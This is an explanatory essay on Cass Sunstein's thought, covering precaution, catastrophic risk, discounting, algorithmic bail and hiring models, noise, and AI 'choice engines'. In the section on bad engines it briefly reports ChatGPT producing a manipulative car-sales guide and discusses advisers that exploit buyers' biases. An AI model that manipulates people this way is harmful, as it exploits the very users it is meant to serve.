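# Cass Sunstein on algorithms, catastrophic risk and regulating AI

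## Risk, precaution and nudging before AI, 1981 to 2012

Cass Sunstein (born 1954) is an American legal scholar who writes on constitutional law, regulation and behavioral economics. He joined the University of Chicago law faculty in 1981, after clerking for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the Supreme Court, and moved to Harvard in 2008. That year he and the economist Richard Thaler published *Nudge*, which made him widely known. From September 2009 to August 2012, under President Obama, he ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major federal regulations. According to his official Harvard Law School profile, *Cass R. Sunstein*, he won Norway's Holberg Prize in 2018 and later served the Biden administration as senior counselor to the secretary of homeland security. In September 2026 he called for a new federal commission to regulate artificial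 intelligence. Much of his reasoning for the commission goes back to his earlier work on arsenic, nuclear power and genetically modified food.

For most of his career, Sunstein has defended cost-benefit analysis, which judges a rule by comparing its expected gains and losses, usually in money. Analysts put a money value on preventing deaths by looking at what people will pay to avoid a small risk. If someone pays $600 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a life is $6 million. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) discussed a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The rule would cost more than $200 million a year, and it might save as few as six lives annually or more than a hundred. At $6 million a life, the annual benefits could be as low as $36 million or more than $600 million, so the rule could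 fail badly or pass easily, depending on unsettled toxicology.

A nudge is an intervention that steers people's choices without forbidding options or adding material incentives. For example, an employer nudges new staff by enrolling them in a pension plan and letting them opt out. Matching their contributions is not a nudge, because it adds a material incentive. Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, such as the default option or the order of a menu. Some choice architecture is unavoidable, since every form has a default and every menu has to start with something. Thaler and Sunstein argued that whoever designs it may as well design it to help. Sunstein's work on nudging and his work on arsenic share the premise that people misjudge in predictable ways, which comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Sunstein had already used this premise to criticize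 a popular doctrine of environmental law.

### Risks on all sides

The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has established its likelihood. It had spread quickly. In a 2003 law review article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein pointed to versions of it in at least fourteen international documents, and the European Union's treaty already made it the basis of environmental policy. He accepted the mild versions, which only allow regulators to act before they have proof, much as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire.

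The version he attacked is much stronger and requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost of regulating is high. The risk must have some scientific plausibility, so one person's unsupported claim is not enough. But the threshold is low, and any risk that meets it creates a presumption in favor of strict control.

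A new drug, for example, may have side effects that no trial has caught, so the principle blocks its sale until long testing is complete. But patients whom the drug would have saved may die during the delay, so by the same low standard of evidence, the principle also blocks the delay. Sunstein calls what those patients lose "opportunity benefits." He also finds them in genetically modified crops, where a ban might cause deaths in poor countries that cheaper and healthier food would prevent.

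In other cases the precaution replaces one hazard with another. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Asbestos substitutes carry their own risks, and a costly arsenic rule may lead households to switch from the public water supply to private wells with more arsenic. Perhaps the clearest example in Sunstein's longer article is ground-level ozone. Low levels may kill people, but there is also evidence that ozone protects against cataracts and skin cancer, so the precautionary principle seems to require both strict limits and no limits.

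Sunstein's last step extends the problem to every expensive rule. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that makes a country poorer may cause deaths by lowering incomes. The studies he cited estimated one such death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending, with one of the more careful estimates at $15 million. On those figures the arsenic rule would cause about 29 deaths a year at $7 million per death, 13 at $15 million and 4 at $50 million, and it might save as few as six lives. He did not vouch for any of these numbers, and economists dispute the link itself. His argument hardly depended on them, because anyone who applies the principle to arsenic on speculative evidence must also apply it to spending $200 million. He concluded that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything between them.

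A defender might answer that precaution is a form of insurance, and that people sensibly pay more for insurance than they would lose on average without it. Sunstein accepts that people will pay extra to avoid a risk. Offered a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, most people take the sure loss, although the gamble would cost them only $19.80 on average. But an insurance premium is normally just money, whereas the precautions in his cases put lives at risk themselves.

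### Why the principle seems to work

If the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, its popularity needs explaining. Sunstein attributes some of it to self-interest, noting that European farmers invoke precaution to keep out American competitors. He attributes the rest to psychology. In his account, people apply the principle to one hazard at a time and overlook the others, and five habits of mind help them do it.

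Loss aversion makes a loss feel worse than an equal gain feels good, so people weigh the harm a new drug might do more heavily than the cures it might bring. A belief that nature is benevolent makes human intervention look like the main source of danger. The availability heuristic leads people to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, which is why air crashes worry them more than heat waves do. Probability neglect means focusing on how bad an outcome would be, with little regard to how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions out of proportion to the danger, and Sunstein thought it highly likely that some of these, such as extra driving, raised their overall risk. He considers system neglect, the failure to trace an intervention's effects elsewhere, the most common of these habits among people who use the precautionary principle.

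This is a persuasive account of how one risk can crowd out another, but it explains less well why governments adopted the precautionary principle. The evidence consists of experiments on individuals and some well-chosen anecdotes, with no test of whether the officials who wrote these treaties were more biased than their opponents. Sunstein also accepts that people are often unrealistically optimistic, that officials neglect distant harms, and that a precautionary rule might counteract these tendencies. He replies that the neglected interests may be on both sides, as they are with nuclear power.

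It is also easy to mistake fear for probability neglect when the probability is unknown. In a Bloomberg column of February 2020, Sunstein used the idea to explain public fear of the coronavirus and wrote that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching it. The United States had 68 confirmed cases at the time. The pandemic later killed more than a million Americans, and the frightened public had judged the danger better than he had.

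### Does anyone hold the strong version?

A natural objection is that Sunstein refuted a principle few people believe in. The most widely accepted wording, which later treaties copied from the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That wording is not paralyzing. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 go further in the same direction, calling for measures to be proportionate and for regulators to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. Sunstein calls the Commission's document generally quite sensible. He considers the weak versions of the principle a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before they will accept any regulation.

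Sunstein anticipated the objection. He replies, with supporting quotations, that many of the precautionary principle's keenest supporters hold the strong reading and that many legal texts adopt it with modest variations. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that where potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate subcommittee that the principle mandates stopping risky activities until science shows that the damage will not occur.

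The reply succeeds against campaigners and some of the documents. It is much weaker against Rio or the Commission, the texts a government lawyer would consult first. It is still useful there, because a cautious government has to decide which risks to be cautious about, and a commitment to precaution doesn't settle which ones. Sunstein cites work by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found Europe more precautionary about hormones in beef and the United States more precautionary about mad cow disease. He says that no country can, as a matter of logic, be highly precautionary about everything. For the weak version, he suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm would justify research, stronger evidence would justify disclosure, and even stronger evidence would justify regulatory controls.

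### Irreversible harm and catastrophe

In 2003 Sunstein declined to offer a replacement for the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he repeats his criticism of the principle but tries to salvage part of it. In the book's fifth chapter, *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, he accepts that precautions make sense for catastrophic risks and irreversible harms, and that some lesser risks deserve a margin of safety. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) develops separate principles for catastrophic risks and irreversible harms.

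The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is based on the idea of an option in finance, a right to act later that people will pay for when they expect to know more by then. Suppose that a development on a wetland would bring in $100 million, and that there is a 20 percent chance it would destroy something irreplaceable worth $400 million. Building now has an expected value of $100 million minus $80 million, or $20 million. A year's study would establish whether the development would cause the harm, but the delay would cut the project's return to $90 million. After the study, the government would build only if the site proved safe, which has an 80 percent chance, so waiting has an expected value of $72 million. That is $52 million more than building now, and waiting would remain better as long as the delay cut the return by less than $75 million.

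The case for waiting depends on the damage being irreversible. If the developer could undo it afterward for $30 million, building at once would be worth $94 million, and waiting would waste $10 million. The example is simpler than the cases Sunstein has in mind, in which regulators lack information about both the size of the harm and its likelihood. It also leaves out that precautions can be hard to undo. Money spent on them may be as unrecoverable as a wetland, and a government that closes its nuclear plants cannot easily reopen them. Under the principle, regulators should value flexibility, but when both choices are hard to undo, they still have to work out which one preserves more of it.

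The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. One reason is that people tend to neglect the expected value of unlikely disasters. A 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to one expected death, and Sunstein had already argued that such a risk deserves extremely serious attention and a good deal of money. Another reason is that a single huge loss can do more damage than the same total loss from scattered events, because its effects spread through a society. When no one can assign probabilities, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein allows that regulators might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He returned to this idea at length in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021).

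People can still take a principle of this kind too far. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) described terrorism and climate change as cases in which people swing between panic and utter neglect. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron began his April 2008 review in the London Review of Books with the book's treatment of Vice President Dick Cheney's "one per cent doctrine." Under that doctrine, a 1 percent chance that terrorists were getting help with a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. Sunstein objects that such a doctrine ignores the downsides of the response. Waldron gave the invasion of Iraq as an example, since it caused a real catastrophe in trying to prevent an imagined one.

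Waldron was less happy with the book's treatment of climate change. In the second chapter, Sunstein defends the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because it would cost the United States a great deal while most of the harm from warming would fall elsewhere. He concedes that a purely national calculation may be morally wrong, and that emissions could be treated as a kind of tort for which emitters owe damages. Waldron found his attention to questions of justice "perfunctory or, at best, sporadic." He also objected to measuring losses by what people will pay to avoid them, since the poor pay less only because they have less.

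Sunstein defends that measure by arguing that people should not have to spend more on their own safety than they think it is worth. This is a fair answer for drinking water, because the households that drink the water also pay for it. It fails for climate change, because the people at risk are mostly not the people who would pay for emissions cuts. "Worst-Case Scenarios" (2007), a warm review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls for more discussion of how well governments can handle such problems. Both of the new principles depend on regulators being able to distinguish real catastrophic risks from fashionable fears.

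### Discounting the future

Catastrophes may also be far in the future, and cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they arrive. A benefit worth B dollars that arrives in t years counts today as B divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. White House guidance of 2003 told agencies to calculate costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 percent. Over 100 years, the divisor is about 19 at the lower rate and about 868 at the higher. If analysts turn lives into money and discount the money, a disaster that would kill a million people in 100 years counts as much as about 52,000 deaths today at 3 percent, and about 1,150 at 7 percent.

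In the last chapter of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which deals with the future, Sunstein argues that these figures are consistent with his view that a person born a century from now matters exactly as much as a person alive today. He defends discounting because analysts apply it to money, which can grow. A dollar invested at 3 percent becomes about $19 in 100 years, so spending it now on something worth only $10 to the people of that time leaves them worse off than saving it for them would. If the present generation is treating later ones unfairly, he would rather it make amends directly, by leaving them richer or better protected, than have agencies stop discounting.

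The argument depends on somebody actually setting the dollar aside for the people who will suffer the harm. A government that declines to cut emissions because the benefits are remote usually spends the money on its own citizens now, rather than putting it in a fund for Bangladeshis in 2100. Even if there were such a fund, a large enough catastrophe would destroy it.

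## Algorithms compared with human judgment, 2006 to 2026

Cost-benefit analysis requires someone to estimate quantities such as how many deaths a given level of arsenic will cause. In *Infotopia* (2006), Sunstein asked how groups can best pool what their members know. He drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that market prices combine much of what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances, knowledge that no planner can collect. Sunstein thought that discussion often combines knowledge less well than prices do. People keep quiet rather than contradict a superior, and groups dwell on facts that every member already knows, so a fact that only one member knows may never come up.

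He preferred prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70 percent. Anyone with better information can make money by trading, which moves the price. He acknowledged that such markets do poorly when traders have little information, as when President Bush was choosing a Supreme Court justice in 2005. *Wiser* (2015), which he wrote with the psychologist Reid Hastie, is a more practical book about meetings. It advises leaders to hold back their own views and recommends collecting anonymous estimates before anyone speaks.

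A statistical model trained on past cases is another way to avoid the faults of a committee. Sunstein's longest argument for such models is about discrimination, which many people would expect them to worsen.

### Proving discrimination

US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It is unlawful even when statistics support it, so a firm may not prefer men as managers on the ground that women, on average, leave sooner. Disparate impact means using a rule that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. If a security firm requires its guards to run at a certain speed and the rule excludes more women than men, the firm must show that the speed is strongly connected to the job. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause covers only disparate treatment, while some civil rights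 statutes also cover disparate impact.

Either is hard to prove against a person. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which Sunstein co-wrote, points out that people may lie about their reasons or not know them. In one classic experiment, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet they denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. When researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name, those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. That is good evidence of discrimination in the job market, but it doesn't show whether a particular employer discriminated against a particular rejected applicant.

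The paper's main claim is that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person if the law requires the right records. It distinguishes two algorithms that people often confuse. The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a score, and the trainer produces the screener from data on past cases. Designers choose which outcome the trainer should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. The screener follows more or less mechanically from those choices, and any bias in it comes from them.

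The paper's appendix expresses this as an equation. Let D stand for the average gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

where f is people's true productivity, g is the outcome the designers chose to measure, h is the ideal prediction of that outcome from the inputs they collected, and t is the score the trained model gives. The terms cancel, so the equation is always true. Its use is in dividing the gap in scores into existing disadvantage and the effects of outcome, inputs and training.

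One of the paper's examples is a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work instead of data entered. Women with more to do at home may work fewer hours without entering less data per hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true gap between men and women is 2 points and the gap in hours is 6. Measuring hours then adds 4 points. If poor inputs add 1 point and a training sample with few women adds another, the scores differ by 8 points, and 6 of those come from the firm's own choices.

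In practice nobody observes true productivity, so the firm needed a substitute for it. An auditor can show that choosing a different outcome would have produced a smaller gap, but cannot calculate how much of the gap comes from existing disadvantage and how much from measuring the wrong thing. The equation is therefore more useful for identifying possible sources of the gap than for assigning blame.

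### Questioning a model

Nobody can tell what a complex screening algorithm will do by reading its code, but anyone with access can run it. A plaintiff's expert could change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes, which is impossible with a manager's memory of an interview. The expert could also retrain the algorithm on the same data. If the new version is much more accurate, the firm may have deliberately made its own version less accurate. Finally, the expert could train a screener on simulated data in which black applicants are the more productive group. If it still favors white applicants, the training algorithm is flawed.

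The choice of which outcome to predict also leaves evidence. If a firm says it trained its model to predict punctuality because it values punctuality above all, its past performance reviews and promotions will show whether that is true.

All this requires the firm to keep the training data, the chosen outcome, the candidate inputs, the training procedure and the screener, and to make them available for experiments. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. They concede that the costs could be large, especially for web search and online advertising, where companies retrain their models constantly and may not store the old versions. Software vendors will also resist disclosing what they sell. In a shorter paper with the same co-authors, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Sunstein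 (2020) accepts that current uses of algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination.

The most contentious proposal is to let some models use race or sex. Suppose black and white residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. A black defendant with two prior arrests then has, on average, the same criminal history as a white defendant with one. A model that can't use race must weigh arrests the same way for everyone, so it overestimates the risk that black defendants pose. If it could use race, it could learn to give their arrests less weight.

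The paper also simulates college admissions with data on 4,274 white and 469 black students. The simulated college admits half of them and allows 14 percent of the class to average below 2.75, the cutoff for mostly Bs. With a race-blind model, 7 percent of the class is black. The share rises to 11 percent if the analysts first adjust the inputs so that both groups have the same averages, and to 19 percent if the model uses race. High-school records predicted college grades differently for black and white students, and the race-blind model rated some black students as likely to do badly when they were among the least likely to. But the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to what a real college could achieve, because black students made up about a tenth of the sample and, on the raw numbers, the college would have to admit nearly all of them. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions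 in 2023.

### Objections and a change in the law

In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess question how much anyone can learn from a model's inputs. Using mortgage data, they trained the same kind of model on different random samples of borrowers. The predictions were similar, but the variables the models used differed from sample to sample. A lawyer who asks which factors a model relied on may therefore get an answer that depends on chance. Removing race from the inputs also does little, since other variables can stand in for it. Gillis and Spiess propose that regulators apply a finished lending rule to a fixed population of borrowers and examine the results.

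This is a good objection to inspecting inputs, but it doesn't weaken the case for experiments, and Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn that a race-blind model may use proxies. Their contrast between transparent algorithms and opaque people seems less convincing. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding disparities between similarly qualified people, regardless of intent, that works on both human and machine decisions. Even so, tests on human decisions can mislead. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) applied the standard test to California police stops, and it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies. Their improved test found consistent discrimination against racial minorities.

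Technology has also moved away from the models the paper describes. An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model did not choose the training data and usually cannot obtain it, and nobody trained the model to predict success in that job. The employer can still change the name on a résumé and compare the answers, but tracing a disparity to its source is much harder.

An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. Federal agencies are now unlikely to demand the records.

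The proposal also loses some of its purpose. Part of its appeal was that people could use a model to quantify a trade-off, such as a 1 percent gain in a firm's productivity from a screener that hires 10 percent fewer minority workers. Those numbers matter most when someone enforces the rule that a disparate impact needs a justification. Private plaintiffs can still enforce it, because the statutes have not changed. In May 2025 a federal judge let applicants over 40 proceed collectively against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which is close to part of what the paper recommends. Good records would also help to prove disparate treatment, which remains unlawful everywhere.

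### Bail

Sunstein's favorite evidence for algorithms is a study of bail by three computer scientists and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who have written with him about discrimination. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on five years of New York City cases. The model used defendants' age, current charge and criminal record to predict who would fail to appear in court, which is the risk New York law requires judges to consider. The researchers simulated a rule that jails the defendants with the highest predicted risk.

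The rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failure to appear in court, although the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. In a city where about 50,000 people spend time in jail each year, the reduction in jailing would keep about 20,000 of them out. Most would be black or Hispanic, since those two groups account for nearly 90 percent of jail stays.

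Judges did worst with the most dangerous defendants. They released 48.5 percent of those the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear and 62.7 percent were rearrested. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, a 2023 lecture on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein blames Current Offense Bias, his term for judges paying too much attention to the current charge. He says this makes them too lenient with a habitual offender arrested for something minor and too harsh with a low-risk person facing a serious charge. He adds Mugshot Bias, based on later work by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who found that judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed in their mugshots.

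Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is a serious difficulty. A judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the data, such as a defendant's family in the gallery or a threat to a witness. If so, jailed defendants may be more dangerous than released defendants with the same record, and the model would underestimate their risk.

The researchers addressed this by comparing judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges released, whose behavior is known, and had the model choose additional people to jail from among them until the total jailed matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the resulting crime rates without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. The comparison is strong evidence that strict judges choose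 the wrong people to jail, but weaker support for the 41.9 percent figure, which depends on releasing people whom judges jailed.

Other research broadly supports the model's advantage. An earlier experiment had found that laypeople predicted reoffending as well as algorithms did. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reproduced that result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially wide when people were not told after each case whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such prompt feedback. According to Harvard Law School's account of a November 2025 talk, Sunstein also cited research by his colleague Crystal Yang in which only 10 percent of judges outperformed an algorithm.

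Better predictions do not guarantee better decisions, because in most courts a judge sees the score and then decides. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, some with a risk score attached. The score lowered the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poor defendants from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. The bail simulation omits this problem because it assumes that courts follow the model's recommendations.

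### Noise

*Noise* (2021), which Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Olivier Sibony, is about unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. The book distinguishes this noise from bias, which is systematic error in one direction. It uses the standard statistical identity that the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. If a group of experts overestimates a risk by 3 points on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average squared error is 9 plus 16, or 25. A formula with the same bias but no noise would have an average squared error of 9.

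*Noise* reports that noise in judgments is often much larger than organizations suppose. At one insurance company, two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55 percent, about five times what executives had expected. In a study of randomly assigned asylum cases, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of the book calls a similar contrast bias. That term fits each judge taken alone, but the difference between judges is noise for an applicant, who does not know which judge will hear the case.

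In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein applied the idea to government agencies. Officials who decide on benefits or prosecutions are noisy, so they treat similar people differently, and an algorithm that gives the same answer to the same facts would end that. He accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflect past discrimination. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he wants agencies to apply a cost-benefit test and use algorithms where officials are more likely to make mistakes. Public distrust is another obstacle, as many people would rather have a human decide, Sunstein and the behavioral economist Lucia Reisch note in *In Praise of Computation* (2025).

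Sunstein gives less attention to a drawback of removing noise. With many judges, an applicant whom one treats unfairly may do better with another on appeal or in a second application. If every office uses the same model, its mistakes affect the same people each time. His claim that AI avoids noise also applies much better to the bail model than to the systems most people now call AI. The bail model returns the same score for the same record, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one time to the next, or change its answer when the user rewords the question.

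### The limits of prediction

Sunstein is more skeptical about predicting how whole societies will behave. In *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), he argues that AI makes better judgments than people in important ways but will never be able to predict some things. His examples include revolutions, hit songs and falling in love.

Sunstein relies on the economist Timur Kuran's account of revolutions. People living under a dictatorship hide their opinions, and each has a private threshold for how many others must protest before they will join. In a group of ten, if one person will protest alone, another will join one protester, a third will join two, and so on, all ten end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two protesters, the first protests alone. An observer would need to know everyone's threshold to tell these groups apart, and people may not know their own until they have to decide.

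Hit songs also depend on social influence. In an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, about 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download them. Some chose independently, while the others were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending largely on what the first listeners happened to like. Quality still mattered at the extremes, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did very badly and those they liked least rarely did very well. Sunstein concedes that an algorithm could predict hits better once it had data on early downloads.

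Romance, too, may depend on mood, timing and what somebody happened to read that morning, even though it involves only two people. Samantha Joel and colleagues gave algorithms a large number of self-reported traits and preferences. The algorithms had some success in predicting who would be popular at a speed-dating event, but could not predict which two people would especially like each other.

Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, brings these cases back to Hayek. The title refers to a dispute about socialism that began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath argued that governments could plan a whole economy and Ludwig von Mises replied that they could not (Knowledge Problem, *AI and Economic Calculation*). Hayek later sided with Mises. Some people now think AI could give planners the information they lacked. Sunstein replies that AI has the same problem as the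 planners, and that the problem is missing data rather than randomness. The distinction matters less than he suggests. If an outcome depends on conversations that have not yet happened, the data do not exist, and a forecaster is no better off than if the outcome were random.

He also overstates some of his evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes his use of a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents, and quotes his claim that the models did "only slightly better" than chance. The organizers compared the models with a simple four-variable formula, which the best models barely beat. The best models' results were disappointing for so much data and computing, but they were better than chance. They explained about a fifth of the variation in children's school grades and in families' material hardship,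 though only about a twentieth for the other outcomes.

Recent forecasting results are harder to reconcile with Sunstein's view. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts about politics, economics and other events. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always guessing 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. It projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants.

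Sunstein accepts that AI may give accurate probability ranges, and that these may narrow as it improves, but he insists that for some problems they will never narrow much. The forecasting results do not refute this, but they suggest that his favorite question, whether AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win in 2008, is the wrong test. A good forecaster in 2006 might have given Obama a 5 percent chance, and his win would not have shown that the forecaster was bad. Sunstein's argument is stronger against central planning, because planners have to think of the questions that a forecasting tournament would give them. Taylor Swift, another of his examples, was a teenager who had not released an album in 2005, and nobody would have thought to ask about her.

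## AI advisers, manipulation and online speech, 2001 to 2026

An algorithm may be able to predict which pension plan would suit a particular employee even if it cannot foresee a revolution. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein proposed using such predictions to set defaults. An ordinary default is the same for everyone, which works badly when people differ. A personalized default would put a 30-year-old worker and a 60-year-old worker in different plans, based on what the employer knows about them or about similar people.

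Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, argues that making everyone choose for themselves is often no more respectful than giving them a default. Some people would rather not choose, and a few pay others to do it for them, so an institution that forces them to choose is overriding what they want. He accepts that personalized defaults have drawbacks, because people who never choose learn little about the options, and a default that copies their past choices may hold them to tastes they would have outgrown.

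### Choice engines

A choice engine uses information about a person to recommend what to buy or do. Sunstein sketched the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it in *Brave New World?* (2024), which a law journal published the following year. He starts with the failures of nudges that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A nudge can therefore improve behavior on average and still leave people worse off. If a choice engine could identify who needed help, it could nudge only those people.

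His main example is buying a car. Suppose a hybrid costs $2,000 more than a similar gasoline car but would save its owner fuel worth $4,000 in today's money. Sunstein cites research by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who found that buyers value a dollar of future fuel costs at 16 to 39 cents. To such a buyer, the $4,000 is worth $640 to $1,560, so she rejects the hybrid and ends up $2,000 worse off. That loss is an internality, a cost people impose on their future selves through ignorance or bias. A choice engine would ask how far the buyer drives and what she likes in a car, add up the costs over the car's life, and rank the options as Good, Better and Best.

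Advising car buyers is harder for a choice engine than Sunstein's example suggests. He imagines a car that costs $800 more and saves $8,000 over ten years. At a 4 percent discount rate, those savings are worth about $6,500 today, and even the most shortsighted buyer in Gillingham's range would value them at over $1,000 and buy the car. A choice engine is useful for closer decisions, where it has to distinguish buyers who neglect fuel costs from those who simply dislike hybrids. Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence on neglect is mixed. Some studies find that buyers respond strongly to gasoline prices, and others find that clear information about fuel costs did not change which cars people bought.

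The engine could also count harm to other people. Suppose that the hybrid would avoid 10 tons of carbon dioxide, and that each ton does $100 of damage, a round number Sunstein uses. If the hybrid cost $4,500 more, the buyer would lose $500 by choosing it, but the $1,000 climate benefit would make it the better car for society. Sunstein suggests that an engine might include such harms by default, include them only on request, or show the ranking both ways. The choice matters more than his relaxed treatment implies. Correcting an internality benefits the buyer herself, but if an engine includes the carbon damage without telling her, she could spend $500 for other people's benefit without knowing it.

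Sunstein allows for choice engines that steer car buyers to different degrees. The mildest offers a menu. A more paternalistic one recommends a single car as "Best For You," and a stronger one makes the buyer click through warnings before choosing another. The strongest would refuse to sell her a car it considers bad for her. Sunstein has a presumption in favor of freedom of choice, but he thinks large internalities can overcome it and may justify mandates such as fuel economy standards. The Obama administration estimated the benefits of its standards at $633 billion, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. If buyers already weigh fuel costs properly, most of the case for the standards disappears. He suggests that choice engines could replace such mandates or help people choose among the cars the mandates allow.

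In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends the same engines as an extension of the liberalism of Hayek and John Stuart Mill, who valued freedom of choice partly because individuals know their own situations best. An engine that adapts to each person and can be ignored allows for that knowledge in a way that a uniform rule cannot.

### Bad engines and good ones

Sunstein worries most about who builds the AI adviser. A designer who profits from expensive cars can use knowledge of a buyer's weaknesses to exploit them rather than to help. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it listed ten tactics, such as showing a luxury model first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. He wants to update consumer protection law for such cases and suggests banning hidden fees and options that are worse than another option in every respect.

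An honest engine may still be biased. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store where the researchers could shuffle products, prices and labels at random. All the models favored products in the top row, though they differed on which column they preferred. They were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the store endorsed. When a seller's AI adjusted a product description slightly to suit the AI buyers, the product could gain a substantial share of sales. Newer models may shop better, but the experiment gives some support to Sunstein's warning, because choice architecture influenced the software that was supposed to free buyers from it.

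Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* makes nearly the opposite objection, that "the Choice Engine's greatest danger is that it works." Mill also valued choosing because it strengthens judgment, as use strengthens a muscle. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years keeps every legal freedom, but may lose the ability to recognize a bad one, which would make her easy for a deceptive engine to exploit. The essay adds that the engine has to classify some of her wishes as biases, so she may gradually adopt its account of what she really wants.

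The essay cites an experiment in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice problems and 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. That supports the claim about lost skills, but the same researchers found that a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Not every skill is worth keeping, either. Most people buy a car every few years and were never good at it, and Sunstein's older argument about people who prefer not to choose applies to them. The objection is stronger for choices that shape a person's character, such as a career or a partner, and Sunstein mentions that a choice engine might help people choose romantic partners.

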